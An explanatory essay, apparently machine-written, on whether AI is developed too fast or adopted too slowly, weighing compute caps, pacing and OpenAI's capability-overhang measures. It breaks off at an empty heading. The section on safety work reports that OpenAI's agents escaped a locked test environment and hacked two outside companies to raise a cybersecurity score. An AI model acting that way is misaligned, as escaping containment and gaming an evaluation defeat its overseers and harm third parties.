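# Is AI built too fast or adopted too slowly? The two diagnoses and the policies they imply

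## What it means for AI to be built too fast or adopted too slowly

Since about 2022, artificial intelligence (AI) models have gained abilities faster than firms, public services and workers have put those abilities to use. Some people think developers are building AI too fast and should slow down. Others think society is adopting it too slowly and should speed up. A third group would slow development of the most capable models while use of existing ones continues to spread. A government concerned about the pace of development could prepare to limit how fast new models appear, and one concerned about slow adoption could subsidise small firms that take up AI.

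Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model by itself turns an input, such as a question or an image, into an output. It does little for an economy until somebody builds it into a tool, others decide to use that tool, and organisations change how they work to make use of it.

### From a model to reorganised work

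Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, describe that passage with a scheme from older research on how innovations spread. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on their work, lists four steps: invention of a method or model, innovation (making a product from it), adoption by people and firms, and diffusion, meaning the changes in processes, organisations, laws and norms that support the new use. Other accounts treat adoption as part of diffusion and list three steps. In the version in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion is persuading large numbers of law firms to use the tool.

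Invoice processing is a simpler example. A building-supplies wholesaler might receive 3,000 supplier invoices a month. Its clerks type the amounts into the accounting system, compare each invoice with the purchase order and delivery note, follow up on any discrepancies, and send the result to a manager for approval.

The invention is a model that can read a creased scan in any layout and pick out the right numbers. Researchers measure progress at this step with benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, and a model that reads 97 out of 100 invoices correctly may do well on one. At the wholesaler, the same model would put 90 wrong entries into the ledger every month, and nobody would know which entries were wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the joint work, Narayanan lists this difference between capability and reliability among the things that hold back the next step,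 in which a software company turns the model into a product. The company has to connect the model to the accounting system, build in a warning for doubtful readings, keep a record for the auditor and make sure that no bill goes out twice.

Then the finance director buys the product, and any survey will now count the wholesaler as an adopter, even if little else has changed. Clerks who do not yet trust the tool will check every entry against the scan, which takes about as long as typing it. The wholesaler saves more when it changes the work itself, by paying small invoices without a manager's signature if they match their orders, moving two clerks to negotiating with suppliers, and persuading its auditor to accept the tool's log as evidence.

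Some of those changes need the consent of outsiders, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, separate the learning curves of individual users from structural, organisational and legal change. Users change slowly but fairly predictably. Institutions may not change for decades, even when the drawbacks of staying the same are obvious. Air traffic control, their example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. They also warn against confusing diffusion with deployment, which is the release of a capability to users. A developer can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people almost at once without changing the wholesaler's approval rules.

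The steps also feed back on one another. The software company learns from the clerks' corrections which layouts the model misreads, and improves the product. How much the frontier depends on such lessons is in dispute. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, a program that surpassed every human chess player after three hours of training against itself, with self-driving cars, which took about two decades because each improvement had to be tested on real roads. Where AI resembles driving, slow adoption also slows the frontier, which limits the gap between them, but where it resembles chess, models can advance far beyond anyone's use of them. The essay concedes that writing code may be closer to chess.

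### Breadth, depth and two kinds of overhang

Adoption is a decision to use AI, and statisticians usually count it as a share of people or firms. Depth of use is how much of the adopter's work AI does. Brookings (2026), a Washington research institute, uses the economists' terms "extensive margin" for adoption and "intensive margin" for depth of use. It cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in which about 70% of firms actively used AI, while the executives themselves used it for about 1.5 hours a week. Diffusion includes adoption, depth of use and the reorganisation around them.

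Many economists class AI with electricity and the internet as a general-purpose technology, one that is useful in most sectors but delivers its full benefits only after they reorganise around it, as factories did around the electric motor. Meanwhile firms must spend on data, training, software and new procedures, which economists call complementary investment. Brookings describes a resulting "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity can dip while firms make these investments and rise once the investments mature. For example, a wholesaler's productivity may dip during the months when its clerks run the old and new processes side by side. Weak early productivity figures are therefore poor evidence either that the technology is useless or that firms are adopting it too slowly.

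In January 2026 OpenAI published two slightly different definitions of "capability overhang". *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between the abilities of AI tools and the use that a typical person makes of them. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. A firm that runs every invoice through a model and then checks every entry by hand could close the first gap but leave the second one large.

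To measure the overhang, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the units of text a model generates while working towards an answer. Among subscribers to the same paid ChatGPT plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this figure compares users only with one another, not with the limit of what the model could do. The figure also doesn't show that anyone earned anything from the extra tokens. The German technology outlet Heise, in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, objected that OpenAI equates heavier use with higher productivity and would itself benefit most from the increase it recommends.

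Writers on AI safety earlier used "overhang" to mean a stock of unused computing power that could allow a sudden jump in capability once somebody found a way to exploit it. If developers stopped training new frontier models for three years while firms went on learning to use the current ones, the capability overhang would shrink. But the computing overhang would grow if chip factories kept running during that time, because more computing power would be available for the next big training run. The possible jump in capability when training resumed would then be larger too.

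### A bottleneck to what?

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* says the bottleneck to "harnessing AI's full potential" is less the supply of models and applications than their "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large, established organisations. The goal in that diagnosis is useful output. The plan also says that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. If the goal is a safe model, the bottleneck is this lack of understanding, and more users would not fix it.

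AI can be built too fast and also adopted too slowly, because the constraint on productivity growth need not be the constraint on safety. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that their arguments about the economy barely overlap with their arguments about safety, and that a reader can coherently accept one set without the other.

Even where output is the only concern, the bottleneck depends on which output the firm wants. If the wholesaler's clerks need six minutes to type in an invoice and the manager takes nine days to approve it, automating the typing saves 300 hours of work a month but doesn't get suppliers their money any sooner. The typing was the bottleneck if the firm wants lower wage costs, but the approval was if it wants the discount for early payment. Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI repeatedly speeds up parts of a workflow that were not holding it back, because earlier technology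 had already taken many of the available gains, while regulation or other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place.

### Too fast for whom, too slow for what

"Too fast" likewise means faster than something else. One candidate is the rate at which firms can absorb new models. The wholesaler may spend half a year fitting its checks to one model's mistakes, and then the vendor may replace that model with one that makes different mistakes. Some critics of the present pace generalise from such cases and suppose that an economy has an adaptive limit, a maximum rate at which it can adjust to new technology. Beyond that limit, they argue, more speed brings problems and little benefit.

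Workers and public institutions adapt more slowly than firms do. A clerk can lose a job in a week and need two years to train for another. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies setting the pace of AI development. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares AI and political institutions to Tolkien's hobbits trying to rouse Treebeard, a sentient tree who takes a full day to say hello.

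The remaining complaint concerns safety work, the effort to test, understand and contain the models. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions by themselves) had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said afterwards that developers may have to pace AI so that society has time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,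 OpenAI, and Meta*), but did not call for an immediate slowdown. Willison (2026) summarised their worry as the combination of intense competition and automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors.

These complaints call for slowing down different things. If firms cannot keep up with new versions, developers could solve that by releasing models less often, without changing what they train in private. A slower release schedule would not have prevented the July escape, because it happened during a developer's own testing.

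"Too slow" also has more than one meaning. It can mean lost output, as when the wholesaler keeps paying for 300 hours of typing, or a hospital with the same habits keeps spending money that it could have spent on patients. It can also mean lost national advantage, as when OpenAI tells governments that countries which seize the opportunity will be ahead "competitively, economically, and socially". Advantage is relative, so if every country doubled its use of AI, output might rise everywhere without any country moving up the ranking. Brookings cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding's view that spreading a general-purpose technology widely can do more for a country's economic power than monopolising its invention, so a government that wants to lead might care whether wholesalers use AI.

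The complaint may also be about unequal access, which can get worse even while average adoption rises quickly. Small firms adopt AI less often than large ones, and speakers of less common languages may have to make do with weaker models. According to the OECD analysis that Brookings cites, adoption grew in 2023 and 2024 more because leaders pulled ahead than because laggards caught up. *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards* (Capelouto, 2026) reports a widening difference in depth of use among OpenAI's business customers.

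### What the gap leaves open

If *C* is what existing models can do and *U* is what people do with them, the gap between them is *G* = *C* − *U*, which widens whenever *C* rises faster than *U*. The formula is only a way to keep the argument clear, because *C* and *U* have no common unit of measurement. "Capability is outrunning use" and "use is lagging behind capability" both mean that *G* is growing, so people who agree on the facts can choose either description.

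The harms depend on different quantities. The danger of agents breaking out of a test comes with *C*, whether or not anyone buys the model. A clerk's job loss comes with *U*, and the difficulty of finding another job depends on how quickly *U* rises across the whole economy, so a wide gap protects the clerk for now. Forgone output depends on the part of *G* that firms could close at a profit. Policies that raise *U* therefore help and hurt different people than policies that hold back *C*, even if both narrow *G* to the same size.

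The cause of the gap matters just as much. If the wholesaler has not automated its invoices because the model misreads too many of them, a better model would help, and slowing frontier AI development would delay that help. If its old accounting system cannot connect to any new tool, a better model would make little difference, and the wholesaler might benefit much more from money for software. If its auditor insists on a human signature, whoever writes the auditing rules would have to address that. A firm with only 40 invoices a month may have considered the product and sensibly declined it. Many small American firms tell the Census Bureau that AI is "not applicable" to their business, which might reflect a sound judgement or a failure to see the uses.

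Impressions of speed are a poor guide to how fast AI is being adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor think they know why adoption feels like a tsunami even where, in their reading, the evidence shows slow diffusion. People who bought a home computer in the 1990s had years to get used to the idea as prices fell. A new AI capability reaches everyone at once, so people must keep deciding whether to use it, and most of the time they decide not to.

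### The positions and the questions that divide them

Those who believe in an adaptive limit want slower AI progress generally, because they think the economy gains little from new models that arrive before it has adapted to the previous ones. Those who think adoption is the constraint want training, better data and clearer rules. OpenAI and the US government have both made this argument, as has Narayanan, who advises policymakers to promote diffusion rather than innovation and expects the transformation to take decades. Supporters of pacing want to be able to limit how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily halting model training, and many of them don't object to wider use of existing models.

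One organisation can hold more than one of these views. In a separate statement on AI progress, OpenAI wrote that AI at around today's capability levels "should diffuse everywhere", while Altman's remark about pacing concerned new levels of capability. These positions are consistent provided current AI can be distinguished from more capable AI, and wider use of the first does not fund faster development of the second.

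The positions differ on three questions. The first is how large the gap is, and whether it looks the same when measured by users, hours of use or money earned. The second is why the gap exists: models may be unreliable, organisations may be slow, rules may forbid use, or the use may not be worth the cost. The third is what pace would be best, given that delay forgoes benefits and haste may cause irreversible harm. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) considers an extreme case of the third question. He asks when rapid progress should continue, and when it should stop, if AI may raise economic growth but may also cause human extinction.

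## The case that models arrive faster than the economy can absorb them

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) popularised the idea that society could hold AI where it is for a while and still enjoy the benefits. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. The letter, which more than 31,000 people have signed, asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies could not agree on one quickly.

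Most of the letter concerns safety. Developers and outside experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, while policymakers set up regulators, audits and rules on liability. The last paragraph adds an economic idea. Having built powerful AI, humanity can enjoy an "AI summer", in which people "reap the rewards" of the systems they have and society gets time to adapt. (The phrase plays on "AI winter", the field's name for periods when its funding dried up.)

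The signatories wanted researchers to spend the pause making existing systems more accurate, robust and transparent, and did not ask anyone to stop using AI. Firms might therefore have had better tools by the end of the summer. But the letter gives no reason to think that society would gain as much from those tools as from more powerful ones, and six months is short compared with the years a firm can take to reorganise.

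### The adaptive limit

Two weeks later, Nardo (2023), in *Excessive AI growth-rate yields little socio-economic benefit*, supplied an economic argument for a much longer delay. Cleo Nardo's post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, has five steps:

1. There is a maximum rate at which an economy can adapt to new technology.
2. Exceeding that rate generally brings no social or economic benefit.
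3. Exceeding it brings serious risks and costs.
4. AI is advancing faster than that rate.
5. AI progress should therefore slow down.

The post treats the economy as a system that regains its balance after a disturbance as prices change, workers change jobs and investors move their money. These adjustments take years because employees have contracts and firms don't reprice everything at once.

Nardo imagines that OpenAI had released ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 in late 2022 and then released nothing better. Workers would hand part of their jobs to it and either produce more or go home earlier. Firms with lower costs would cut prices, and some businesses that could not have made a profit before would open. After some years, people would have more money, more leisure, and cheaper and better goods. On this account, the gains come only once prices have adjusted, dismissed workers have found new jobs,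 and investment has moved. A stronger model released during this adjustment adds to the disruption without bringing the gains sooner.

The harms on the list include unemployment, inflation, inequality, fraud, other crimes and human extinction. The risk of extinction does not depend on how fast an economy adjusts, so it belongs in a separate argument about whether anyone can control the models.

Nardo's rough intuition is that adjusting to a shock the size of ChatGPT takes five to ten years. Students spend three to six years at university. Employees change jobs every five to ten years, politicians face re-election on a similar timescale, and a company can survive for about as long in an economy that no longer suits it. Large government projects take two to ten years. GPT-4 followed ChatGPT by about three months, counting its early appearance in Microsoft's Bing search engine. By Nardo's estimate,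 OpenAI could have held GPT-4 back until some time between 2028 and 2033 and society would have had the same benefits, because firms shed jobs over years whichever chatbot they use.

These durations show when a turnover finishes, which is a poor guide to when it starts, and none of them measures how long a firm takes to start using a model. If every employee kept a job for exactly five years, and people had started at random times, a fifth of all jobs would still open each year, and employers could begin filling them differently in the first month. Even if the adjustment took ten years, a better model would have plenty of time to be useful before it ended.

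### A speed limit on training

The post took its practical proposal from an earlier post. Eight days after the pause letter, Nardo (2023) suggested in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* that humanity should limit the growth of AI training runs to 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the largest permitted run would grow by about 58% a year (10^0.2 ≈ 1.58), doubling every 18 months and increasing a hundredfold each decade. Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research institute Epoch AI, had suggested the figure of 0.2.

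The model for the proposal was the 2°C target in climate policy, a single number that people with different reasons and different policies could all support. For that purpose *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* deliberately offers no justification for 0.2 in particular. It does give a formula. Computation is counted in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations, and the ceiling *F* in year *t* is

log₁₀ *F*(*t*) = 24 + 0.2 × (*t* − 2022).

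The ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOPs at the start of 2022, roughly the size of the largest runs at that time. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 28 times as much, and the ceiling reaches that level in late March 2029, 7.2 years after the start of 2022. This is the closest the two posts come to connecting the ceiling with the adaptive limit, because a step as large as the one to GPT-4 would take about seven years, within the range of five to ten. The match may be a coincidence, since nobody has shown that a given increase in computation disturbs the economy by a given amount.

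In 2023 the post put actual growth at about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly 3.2-fold, but later estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates about fourfold growth a year, faster than the peak growth of mobile phone adoption (twofold) or genome sequencing (3.3-fold). Longterm Wiki reports Epoch's range as four- to fivefold. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates 3.55-fold growth a year by comparing the cluster of chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with one planned for 2026.

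| | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nardo's cap | 1.58× | 0.20 | 18 months | 10 years |
| Nardo's 2023 estimate of actual growth | 3.2× | 0.50 | 7 months | 4 years |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | 3.55× | 0.55 | 6.6 months | 3.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 4× | 0.60 | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| Upper figure in Longterm Wiki | 5× | 0.70 | 5 months | 2.9 years |

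If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers achieve in under three years the growth that the cap would spread over ten. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, developers may have used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs for the models they trained in 2024. The cap would not allow a run of that size until the middle of 2034. The same source expects a data centre in Abilene, Texas, to be able to support runs of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOPs in 2026, which the cap would not allow until 2040. Adopting the original schedule now would therefore require developers to go back to smaller training runs.

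Readers saw this problem in 2023, when GPT-4 had already exceeded the ceiling. One of them wanted the ceiling to start from the current frontier, since otherwise every developer without a GPT-4 equivalent would have second-class status until 2029. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* sets the start at January 2022 because a ceiling that began on the day of an agreement would reward whoever dragged out the talks. In the comments, Nardo added that nuclear non-proliferation had worked even though it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. The reader replied that those powers could threaten anyone who broke the rules, while OpenAI could not use GPT-4 to do the same.

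Another objection was that the cap could create a computing overhang, a stock of unused computing power. If the cap rises more slowly than the supply of chips, it becomes ever easier for somebody to break the rules and jump ahead. The cap rises slightly faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But AI developers also buy more chips each year, so unused computing power could still accumulate. One reader suggested slowing growth from its current rate while letting the cap close the gap gradually. Another thought that policing a few rule-breakers might be easier than making AI safe in a hurry.

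Computation is also an imperfect measure of capability. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez compares capping it to limiting a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. She cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that in early 2025 released a model to rival the best American ones, reportedly after training it with a fraction of the computing power. The original proposal accounts for this by counting "effective" computation, so if a major new method halves the operations needed for a given result, each operation counts double. That makes the cap much stricter than it looks. If better methods tripled what developers got from each operation every year, a cap that rose by 58% a year would force them to cut the raw computation in their largest runs by almost half annually (1.58 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.53). A regulator would also have to measure efficiency gains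 inside companies that have strong incentives to hide them. One commenter suggested tracking progress with a basket of benchmarks, as statisticians track inflation with a basket of goods.

Another reader asked why the ceiling should rise at a fixed rate, and preferred a moratorium until researchers understood the models better. That is a fair objection from anyone whose main worry is control. A steadily rising ceiling suits someone who thinks the economy absorbs new capability at a roughly constant rate and that nothing is lost by waiting for the economy to catch up.

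### Do better models bring nothing?

The case for slowing down depends mostly on the claim that building models faster than the economy can absorb them brings no benefit. If that claim is false, a slowdown would sacrifice some of the value of better models. Suppose that out of 100 firms, 10 use AI in the first year, 20 in the second and 30 in the third, and that each user gains one unit of value a year. The total over three years is 60 units. If the model had been twice as valuable to each user from the start, the total would have been 120, even with the same adoption.

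The annual benefit is *B* = *N* × *v*, where *N* is the number of users and *v* is the value each user gets. An adaptive limit may slow the growth of *N*, but it does not by itself stop *v* from rising. A better model can raise *v* for everyone who already has the old one.

The claim can still be true if each new model requires firms to reorganise again. Suppose a model twice as good arrives at the start of the second year, and every firm using AI that year must spend all of it changing its procedures, with no benefit in the meantime.

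| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model throughout | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Better model in year 2, no refitting | 10 | 40 | 60 | 110 |
| Better model in year 2, a year of refitting | 10 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| New model in years 2 and 3, a year of refitting for each | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Even with a lost year, a single upgrade comes out ahead within three years. Firms do badly only if replacements keep arriving before the last refit has paid for itself and they cannot decline them, since a firm that can keep its old model can stay on the first row. A firm may have to upgrade because the vendor retires the old version or a rival with the new one undercuts its prices, but somebody would have to show that these circumstances are common.

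How much refitting a new model really requires will vary between firms. The wholesaler that automated its invoices would have to redo the checks it had fitted to the old model's mistakes, but its connection to the accounting system, its new approval rules and its auditor's consent would mostly survive. A commenter on Nardo's post similarly said that software vendors generally handle most of the change themselves, so switching is relatively easy for customers. Another remarked that GPT-4 did much the same things as GPT-3.5 with fewer errors. OpenAI sold it as the premium version of a free service, and people who thought the extra quality worth paying for could move straight to it, which raised *v* with hardly any reorganisation.

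Late adopters avoid even this cost, because they can skip the old models. Developing countries often skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones, and one reader wrote that no company starting with language models in 2024 would install GPT-2, then GPT-3, then GPT-4. An early release may even save a firm money, because a firm that starts with the better tool never builds procedures around the worse one. It can also cost the firm money if the firm holds off in expectation of something better still, but that is part of the question of why adoption lags.

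Nardo replied that ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 might shift about 10% of labour into different work, counting indirect effects, and that GPT-4 might shift another 4%. Nardo argued that it would be better to "flatten the curve" of that reallocation over five to ten years than to have it happen in three months. The countries that industrialised first suffered severe shocks, and Nardo thought they would have done better if the change had taken about twice as long. Countries that industrialised later could at least copy the remedies as well as the machines.

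This argument is more plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that extra speed brings no benefit. Moving 10% of labour over five to ten years is 1% to 2% of workers a year, and at that rate GPT-4's extra 4% would take another two to four years. If the economy could not adjust any faster, firms would work through the two sets of changes one after the other. They would finish at the same time whether GPT-4 came out immediately or only after the first adjustment, and nobody would lose a job sooner because of the early release. Smoothing matters only if the economy can adjust faster than is good for people, and in that case some of the benefits also come faster.

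The conflict goes away if firms dismiss workers faster than other employers can rehire them. Suppose better models let firms shed 4% of workers a year while other employers can take on only 2%. Unemployment then rises by two percentage points a year. Firms and their customers gain from the better models, partly at the expense of the people who lose their jobs. This is a real reason to go slower, although doing so would delay the gains.

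Some readers doubted that workers could adapt, however slow the change. They argued that automation moved workers from farms to factories and then to services, and that once machines can do the services, there may be no sector left for workers to move to. Another reader replied that people in 1823 could not foresee the next jobs either. Nardo thought voters would choose redistribution if they needed it, as long as change did not outpace elections, which take five to ten years to correct mistakes. This depends on voters keeping their power, which another commenter expected them to lose if AI concentrated wealth and military force in a few hands.

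### The argument in 2026

People still argue for an "AI summer", a period of benefiting from existing models without building more powerful ones, well after the letter that named it. On the *80,000 Hours* podcast, Rodriguez points out that if governments stopped companies from building anything more powerful tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini exactly as before. She adds that we have "barely scratched the surface" of what existing models could do for science, medicine and the economy.

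Amodei wants to slow frontier AI development because he thinks capabilities are outrunning the ability to control them. A 2026 column in The National, an Emirati newspaper, sets that debate aside and argues that firms would benefit from a slowdown anyway, because it would give them time to reorganise around the tools they already have. It cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025, and research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, which estimated that generative AI was used in only 5.7% of working hours by August of that year.

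This is an argument from lost productivity, but its evidence supports a weaker conclusion. If firms have used only a little of the AI they already have, they would lose little from a pause, but they would not necessarily gain from one. They have time to reorganise now, whether or not a developer releases something new next month, and new releases cannot interrupt a redesign that a firm has not begun. To show a gain, the column would need cases in which new releases made firms abandon or repeat work.

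The column also cites a randomised trial by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on familiar projects when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The column attributes the slowdown to organisational bottlenecks. But the trial tested individual programmers on code they knew well, and the result could just as easily reflect weak tools, in which case better models would help.

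In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, from September 2026, Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, says that most enterprise customers don't use the most advanced models. A slowdown would therefore do them little harm, but it might not help them much either. Mikhailov adds that developers might gain more than their customers, because they could sell their existing models without spending billions of dollars on training new ones.

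Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship whom PYMNTS also interviewed, expects the problem to solve itself because it only makes economic sense for developers to advance as fast as the market can absorb. That would be true if developers cared only about what they could sell in the next year or two, but the economist Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, gives reasons to think they don't in Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* (2026). Many in the industry believe that the first company to build a fully self-improving model will gain a permanent lead. The heads of the leading companies don't trust one another with that much power, and they also fear that China will catch up. Rajan himself doubts that any lead would last, given how often the leader has changed. But as long as developers believe it would, weak demand for their newest models won't slow them down.

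Venkatesh Rao makes the most ambitious version of the productivity argument. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) argues that pacing serves the accelerationist goal of advancing technology as fast as possible. His slogan, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a soldiers' maxim about avoiding mistakes by not hurrying. Applied to the economy, the slogan would be true if a slower frontier saved more time on botched projects, repeated refits and political backlash than it lost by delaying new models. In the table above, this describes firms that start on the bottom row and move to the top one. Firms on the second row would only be delayed.

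Others are more concerned with how much change society can bear than with output. James Betker (2026), a machine-learning engineer, fears in *We Should Slow Down* that great technological progress in a very short time will strain "social infrastructure" that is already fragile. He also worries about the two companies he sees as leading the field, because they have debts to repay and valuations to justify. He expects competition to push them to move too fast if AI is as transformative as they expect, and a major recession if it isn't. He thinks only government can slow them down.

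Betker gives no estimate of how fast would be safe, and his argument doesn't depend on Nardo's claim that extra speed is worthless. New models could be enormously useful and still come too quickly for schools, courts and welfare offices. He is enthusiastic about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and looks forward to small companies using them. So he wants the most powerful AI to advance more slowly and ordinary AI to spread more widely, although good open models pressure the leading companies to stay ahead.

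*When a sector goes too fast, it loses support* (2026) describes the strain with "pace layers", a picture of society as a stack in which the top layers change in days and the bottom ones over decades. It uses the Soviet Union as a cautionary example. The state forced commerce and art to move at the pace of its five-year plans, and lost both support and innovation as a result. The fast layers depend on the slow ones, so an industry that moves faster than the public will accept may be unable to build. There are already signs of this. Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, and Mint's column describes American political leaders who want to pause approvals for new data centres.

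Rajan welcomes such a pause, and he mixes the two kinds of argument. He notes that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly and that his own bank still lacks a chatbot that can sort out a failed transfer. But he worries about what happens when adoption speeds up. Developers that spend heavily on training need revenue soon, which is why, he says, Anthropic has set up a joint venture called Ode to put its engineers inside companies outside the technology sector. A company can use AI to replace its workers, which brings in money quickly, or it can redesign jobs and retrain people, which takes longer but preserves stability. The financial pressure favours replacement. On this account, rapid model development harms workers even if firms never use the newest models, because developers still have to recover the cost of training them.

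Rajan's remedy has a drawback that the AI summer was supposed to avoid. With fewer data centres, computing power would be scarcer and AI more expensive to use. He counts this as an advantage because it makes replacing employees less attractive, but it would also deter hospitals and small firms that want to use AI well. He expects investors to respond to the shortage by cutting back on new models, but developers who believe they are racing for permanent leadership might instead keep training and charge their customers more. Two other measures he mentions, a tax on companies' use of AI and credits for training employees, would protect workers from rapid replacement more directly.

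## The case that slow adoption is the constraint

Slowing AI development would not, by itself, save any time for a wholesaler whose clerks still type in every invoice. Some people therefore think governments should worry less about how fast developers build models and more about how slowly everyone else adopts them. They make two separate arguments for this view.

OpenAI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argue that existing models could already save time and money, so people who don't use them are losing gains they could have today. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI changes an economy only as it spreads, that this takes decades, and that institutions can use those decades to adapt. The two arguments are hard to combine, because governments should end delay as soon as they can if it is pure loss, but should want to keep some of it if it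 gives institutions time to adapt.

### Gains within reach

OpenAI measured the capability overhang by counting reasoning tokens. A model usually generates more of them when a question is harder, so OpenAI assumes that someone who uses many of them is giving the model more demanding work. It compared only ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who all pay $20 a month and have the same access to reasoning models and tools.

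| Comparison | Tokens per user | Tokens per message |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber at the 95th percentile against the median subscriber | 7 times | almost 3 times |
| Average OpenAI employee against the typical subscriber | 15 times | more than 5 times |
| Subscribers in leading countries against those in lagging countries | 3 times | not given |

The country comparison covers the 70 or more countries where ChatGPT has the most users. Harder questions explain only part of the sevenfold gap between individuals. If the same people rank highest on both measures, the heavy users must also send about 2.3 times as many messages as the median user (7 ÷ 3).

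OpenAI also found that countries differ most in how much they use ChatGPT for coding, where users in Singapore send more than three times as many messages as the average user in a typical country. For information and creative media, the leading countries are only 46% ahead. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. The Enterprise figures are better evidence of unused capability than the sevenfold ratio, because these users' organisations have already paid for the tools, although some users may have no data to analyse.

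Token counts measure how much processing a model does, not how good the user's results are. Suppose two clerks ask a model to reconcile a supplier's account. One attaches the right files and gets the correct answer after 2,000 tokens. The other forgets the delivery notes and gets three wrong answers using 14,000 tokens, which counts as seven times as deep a use of AI by OpenAI's measure.

OpenAI links deeper use to productivity by citing a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. The workers estimated the savings themselves, and those whose jobs suit AI best would probably both use more features and save more time. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, claims in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) that differences between countries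 "already translate into real productivity gains", but a survey of individual workers cannot show this.

He also describes the overhang as a gap between the people who take advantage of AI and everybody else. That gap measures inequality, which can change independently of how much of the models' ability people use. The ratio between heavy and typical users would still be seven if every subscriber used twice as many tokens, and it would fall if the heavy users lost interest. A government could therefore reduce the ratio without anyone gaining anything.

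OpenAI acknowledges a further problem with the ranking of countries. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest average use of reasoning among subscribers, ahead of many richer countries, but a $20 subscription takes a larger share of income there, so only the keenest users may subscribe. For example, if 20 in every 100 people in a rich country subscribe and use 50 units each, while 2 in every 100 in a poor country of equal size subscribe and use 100 units each, the poor country has double the average per subscriber but a fifth of the total use (200 units per 100 people against 1,000). Osborne's inference from the ranking that the gap between countries "isn't driven by income alone" may be true, but comparing subscribers is a weak way to test it.

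OpenAI argues that its method understates the overhang because it leaves out subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan and companies that connect to the models directly. That argument is reasonable if the aim is to measure how far typical use falls short of the most advanced use, but it does not help establish what the extra use would be worth.

The report mostly recommends services that OpenAI offers. OpenAI proposes to work with governments on AI in schools, certificates in AI skills, support for start-ups, health care, cybersecurity and disaster response. By January 2026 it had partnerships with 11 countries. Estonia has put ChatGPT into every secondary school, and the Australian agreement includes a A$7 billion computing campus in Sydney. Heise's complaint that OpenAI would profit from the increase it recommends therefore applies to the remedies as well as the measurements. A government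 can't determine from a token count whether its hospitals need more ChatGPT, a competitor's model or a newer records system.

The gains may still be real. The report describes Fleurique Franke, a Dutch doctor whose two clinics serve about 4,300 patients. She has ChatGPT draft replies to patients based on national guidelines, then checks and personalises them, and estimates that this saves a third of her time. If other doctors could do the same without making more mistakes, slow adoption would be wasting a great deal of their time. But the figure is her own estimate, and a vendor chose the example.

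### Weak demand and national power

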